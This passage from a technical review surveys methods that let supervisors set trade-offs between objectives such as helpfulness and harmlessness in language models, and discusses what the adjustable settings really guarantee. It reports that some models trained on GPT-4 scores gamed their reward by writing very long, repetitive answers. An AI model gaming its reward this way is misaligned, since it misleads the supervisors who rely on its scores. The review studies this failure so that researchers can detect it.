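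A merged model may still differ from one trained directly for the same weighting of objectives. Tsoi and Dönmez compared the two on Alpaca-7B at intermediate weightings, with one training run per weighting. On average, the merged models differed from the directly trained ones by 1.11 points on helpfulness and 1.18 on harmfulness. Using the nearest trained model instead gave gaps of 1.06 and 2.32. Merging was better overall, but it did badly when helpfulness had 90 percent of the weight.

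Researchers have tried to improve the merging. *VC-Soup* (2026) attributes problems with merging to interference between copies trained on inconsistent values. *Bone Soups* (2025) trains each copy on a mixture of criteria from the start, and *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) varies the merging proportions by context and network layer.

Another approach is to train a single model that takes the weights as an input, as some simulated robots do. Lee and colleagues put the weights in the prompt, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". Their method, MAESTRO, also decides which weights to practise on:

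1. The program draws weights at random, has the model answer prompts under them, and scores the answers.
2. It shifts the probability distribution towards the weights for which the model got the lowest weighted scores.
3. It draws new weights from this distribution and trains the model on them.

No fixed distribution of weights worked for every pair of criteria. Training mostly on balanced weights was enough for harmlessness and helpfulness, but it produced hardly any range of trade-offs for humour and helpfulness. A low score doesn't always mean that more training would help, since some combinations may be hard to satisfy.

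The table shows Lee and colleagues' results for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, a set of prompts for testing safety. The hypervolumes and lowest scores are averages over five random seeds.

| Method | How the user sets the trade-off | Hypervolume | Lowest weighted score at any setting | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | Merging proportions | 8.79 | 0.29 | 18.5 |
| Bone Soups | Merging proportions | 9.48 | 0.41 | At least 18.8 |
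| Rewards-in-Context | Target scores in the prompt | 6.60 | 0.02 | 20.1 |
| Panacea | Weights inside the network | 7.72 | 0.32 | 20.4 |
| MAESTRO | Weights in the prompt | 10.59 | 0.76 | 9.0 |

On a summarising task, MAESTRO and Bone Soups had nearly equal hypervolumes, 1.478 and 1.470. Rewards-in-Context, the only method in the table that takes a desired result as its input, had the lowest. That is a little discouraging for supervisors who would rather name a result than a weight, but the method learns by imitating scored examples, which may explain the difference. Lee and colleagues had to build their own version of Panacea, so its result may be lower than its inventors would get.

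Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, put the weights into the network's parameters instead. Their method, LambdaMix, leaves the original model unchanged and adds one adapter, a small set of extra parameters, for each criterion. The user's weights determine how much of each adapter is mixed in. LambdaMix trains the adapters together, unlike the copies in a rewarded soup. During training, it draws a set of weights and uses them both to mix the adapters and to score the answers.

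Tests of LambdaMix used models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. With helpfulness and harmlessness as criteria, its hypervolume on the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 was 0.87, against 0.78 for the best of the other methods, which put the weights in the prompt. Changing the weights also moved the average helpfulness score by up to 1.93 points, against 0.30. When training varied only the mixture, or only the weights on the scores, this movement fell below 0.14 points, so the two have to vary together. LambdaMix trained on 32,000 sample answers, while five separately trained models needed 160,000. On a fourth model, Olmo 3 7B, a method that switches between separately trained adapters had a higher hypervolume than LambdaMix.

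The clearest trade-off came from a test in which the models solved maths problems while following instructions about format, length or wording. As the weight on correctness rose from 0 to 1, the 27-billion-parameter model's share of correct answers rose from 47 to 95 percent, while the share of instructions it followed fell from 98 to 75 percent. A supervisor can understand these numbers without seeing any sample answers. Neither paper compares LambdaMix with MAESTRO, so it isn't clear which is better.

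### Steering the model while it writes

Developers can also adjust a language model's choices as it writes, without changing the model itself. The model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, sampling each according to its probability. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) describes the usual method, in which a reward model for each criterion scores the partial answer at every token, and the user's weights determine how strongly each score changes the probabilities.

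Adding a criterion this way requires a new reward model but no retraining of the chatbot. *MATO* (2026) points out that this still takes a lot of training if people keep adding criteria, and describes the criteria in ordinary language instead, as in "use concise language". Running several reward models at every token is also slow. *PARM* (2025) replaces them with one small reward model that takes the weights as an input, and *UniARM* (2026) does something similar with a weighted mixture of the criteria's descriptions. Multi-objective decoding (2024), an older method, combines the next-token predictions of several fine-tuned models, so all of them have to run at once.

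*Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) compares candidate continuations in pairs instead of picking the one with the highest total score. The paper shows that picking the highest score is unstable if someone has tampered with the reward models, while the output of its method for combining comparisons changes only in proportion to the tampering. For helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, it reports the best balanced frontier of six decoding methods, with a harmonic mean of 0.797. A harmonic mean favours balance, so this result matters less to a supervisor who cares mostly about one criterion.

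### A dial is not an outcome

Most of these methods give the user a dial, and it's easy to assume that setting it to 80 percent produces 80 percent of something. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. One scores (1, 0) on helpfulness and brevity, the other scores (0, 1), and the base model gives each a probability of 0.5. Fine-tuning usually penalises departures from the base model. The ideal result gives answer y the probability

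π(y) = π₀(y) exp(w·r(y) / β) / Z,

where π₀(y) is its original probability, w·r(y) is its weighted score, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 0.5, the expected results are as follows.

| Weights | Expected helpfulness and brevity |
|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.50, 0.50) |
| (0.8, 0.2) | (0.77, 0.23) |
| (1, 0) | (0.88, 0.12) |

A supervisor who wants (0.90, 0.10) can't get it with any weights at this setting. Someone would have to lower β to about 0.45, and the supervisor can't tell this from the dial. A lower β also lets the model drift further from the base model to get high scores, which makes any flaw in the reward models more serious.

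The same weights can also have a different effect with another model. If the base model gives the first answer a probability of 0.1, weights of (1, 0) raise it to only 0.45. If a new reward model for helpfulness gives scores twice as large, the language model with equal weights chooses the first answer 73 percent of the time instead of 50.

Real dials are less regular than this. On the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, Karouzos and Aletras moved the LambdaMix dial through eleven settings and found one step where more weight on helpfulness lowered the average helpfulness score. With weights in the prompt, this happened at three steps. In another test, a 27-billion-parameter model rewrote comments to hide personal details, and in one version of that test five of the eleven settings gave identical scores.

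Single answers can change even less predictably than the averages. When asked about manipulation techniques in marketing, the LambdaMix model declined with all the weight on harmlessness (harmlessness score 10.6), explained false scarcity with equal weights (5.8), and described price anchoring with all the weight on helpfulness (7.8). The answer therefore scored as less harmful with no weight on harmlessness than with equal weights.

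Tsoi and Dönmez conclude that a weight is "not a promise", partly because the result depends on how the model generates its answers. As with requests to return-conditioned agents, the supervisor should choose among measured results, and an engineer can then find the weights that produce the chosen one. In the two-answer example, a result of (0.80, 0.20) requires weights of about (0.85, 0.15).

### Setting a minimum instead of a weight

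Many supervisors would find it more natural to ask for the most helpful answer that is harmless enough. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) presents a method for this called SITAlign, which steers a model while it writes. At each token, it does the following:

1. It takes ten likely next tokens.
2. For each one, it samples ways of finishing the answer and uses the reward models to estimate the final score on every criterion.
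3. It calculates a weight for each criterion that has a minimum. If the answer is already well above the minimum, the weight is zero.
4. It adjusts the probabilities with the exponential formula above and draws the next token.

The supervisor sets a minimum score and the program works out the weights, much as in a constrained MDP. To find a suitable minimum, the researchers generated answers with Zephyr-7B, sorted them by harmlessness score, and had GPT-4 judge whether they were harmless. Over 90 percent of the answers scoring at least −12 passed. This partly solves the problem of meaningless scores, because a supervisor can understand a 90 percent pass rate much better than a score of −12. The supervisor still has to decide whether that pass rate is high enough.

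SITAlign was given helpfulness as its main criterion and a minimum for harmlessness. It beat multi-objective decoding by 22.3 percent on how often GPT-4 judged its answers at least as helpful as the baseline's. Multi-objective decoding did better on harmlessness. SITAlign gave up harmlessness above the minimum to gain helpfulness, as the supervisor had asked. When the researchers raised the minimum, helpfulness fell and harmlessness rose slightly, then levelled off.

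The minimum applies to the average score, so a single answer can still fall below it. The program also approximates the weights to save time, and its estimates of how an answer will end may be wrong. For a company that must never reveal customers' addresses, a separate filter would be safer than a minimum average score.

*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) builds minimums into the training instead. Its method learns directly from comparisons between answers, without separate reward scores, and produced models with 1.3 billion parameters that beat the alternatives on every measured criterion. Models trained this way take less computation to use, but a supervisor who wants a different minimum may have to train the model again.

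Both methods still maximise the main criterion, unlike an aspiration set with an upper limit. The SITAlign paper raises the possibility that minimums could reduce the over-optimisation of reward models but leaves it for future research. Minimums might help with the criteria that have them, because the program stops pushing those scores up once an answer is good enough, but they don't protect the helpfulness score in this way.

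### Serving people with different values

People who use a chatbot or are affected by it may disagree about what they want from it. Vamplew and colleagues propose multi-objective learning to serve them, using three senses of pluralism from earlier work by Taylor Sorensen and others: a system can consider several values, let each user adjust the balance between those values, or make one decision that takes a whole group into account.

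Suppose a chatbot has three settings, which score (9, 2), (6, 6) and (3, 9) for helpfulness and brevity on a scale from 0 to 10. Ana puts 80 percent of the weight on helpfulness, and Ben puts 80 percent on brevity.

| Setting | Ana's satisfaction | Ben's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| (9, 2) | 7.6 | 3.4 |
| (6, 6) | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| (3, 9) | 4.2 | 7.8 |

If the chatbot writes a notice that both people have to read, a rule that protects the worse-off person will choose (6, 6). If it talks to each of them privately, each can have their favourite setting without compromise.

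Adjustable settings are therefore most useful when an answer affects only the person who asked for it. Instructions for making a weapon affect other people, so the user shouldn't be able to turn harmlessness down to zero. Karouzos and Aletras recommend testing the available settings for harmful answers and restricting them where necessary. The company first decides which part of the attainable set is acceptable, and users choose within that part.

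For group decisions, Vamplew and colleagues suggest giving each person their own utility function over the shared criteria and then combining the results. Under some combining rules, a person can gain influence by using bigger numbers. In the earlier example, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the generalised Gini rule preferred satisfactions of 5 and 4 to satisfactions of 8 and 2. If the first person doubles all their scores, these become (10, 4) and (16, 2), and the rule prefers the second option, by 6.2 to 5.8. The Nash welfare function avoids this problem by taking the root of the product of the satisfactions, and it prefers the first option on either scale.

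The system can also learn a person's preferences during use. In earlier work by Hadassah Harland and colleagues, an agent learns a set of policies and watches how the user reacts to each action. If the user seems displeased, the agent apologises, updates its estimate of what they want, and switches policies without retraining.

In 2024, Vamplew and colleagues knew of no agent that combined different values with different people's utility functions. One obstacle was a lack of suitable data. The PRISM project collects the kind of data the proposal needs by asking people from many countries to rate answers on factuality, safety, creativity and other qualities, and to say how much each quality matters to them. But all the conversations are in English, and the participants are online workers.

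### What is missing for long-running agents

The experiments above score single answers, which in the tests by Lee and colleagues were at most 128 tokens long. An agent that organises a conference may send hundreds of messages and make dozens of bookings. Every message could be polite and helpful while the agent books two speakers into the same room at the same time. Its supervisor needs criteria for the whole task, such as the total cost, the number of mistakes somebody had to fix, and whether the agent did anything it couldn't undo. Low risks at each step can also add up to a much higher risk for the whole task. If each of 200 steps has an independent 0.1 percent chance of serious harm, the chance of harm somewhere in the task is 18 percent.

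Language models can also easily earn high reward in the wrong way. When Tsoi and Dönmez trained models on answers scored by GPT-4, some wrote up to about 970 words and repeated themselves in more than 95 percent of their answers. Truthfulness and helpfulness seemed to conflict, although early measurements had suggested they should improve together. After the researchers limited the repetition, both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15. Much of the apparent trade-off may therefore have come from how the models generated text. However, the same reward model scored both versions, so the scores may have risen simply because it penalizes repetition. A supervisor looking at the first map would have weighed truthfulness against helpfulness unnecessarily.

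One check is to score the same answers with reward models that were not used in training. When Lee and colleagues did this, MAESTRO stayed ahead, but the frontier of Rewards-in-Context collapsed. For an agent, the equivalent would be to check its bookings and payments instead of relying on a model's scores for its messages.

Measuring each point would also take much longer. For eleven settings and two criteria, the sampling bound used to check learned maps requires 1,356 runs per setting, or 14,916 in all, to estimate every average to within 5 percent of its range with 95 percent joint confidence. A chatbot can produce that many answers quickly, but if each run is an hour-long task, 100 agents working in parallel would need more than six days. That is a good reason to test only the few settings the supervisor is seriously considering.

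None of these papers describes a deployed language model that shows its supervisor a frontier as well as a setting. The papers chart frontiers for other researchers, while the user gets a weight, a minimum score or a sentence in a prompt. Such a product may exist, since papers about training methods wouldn't necessarily mention it. At least for the maths test, one would be easy to build, because the eleven measured pairs of correctness and compliance would fit in a small menu next to the dial.
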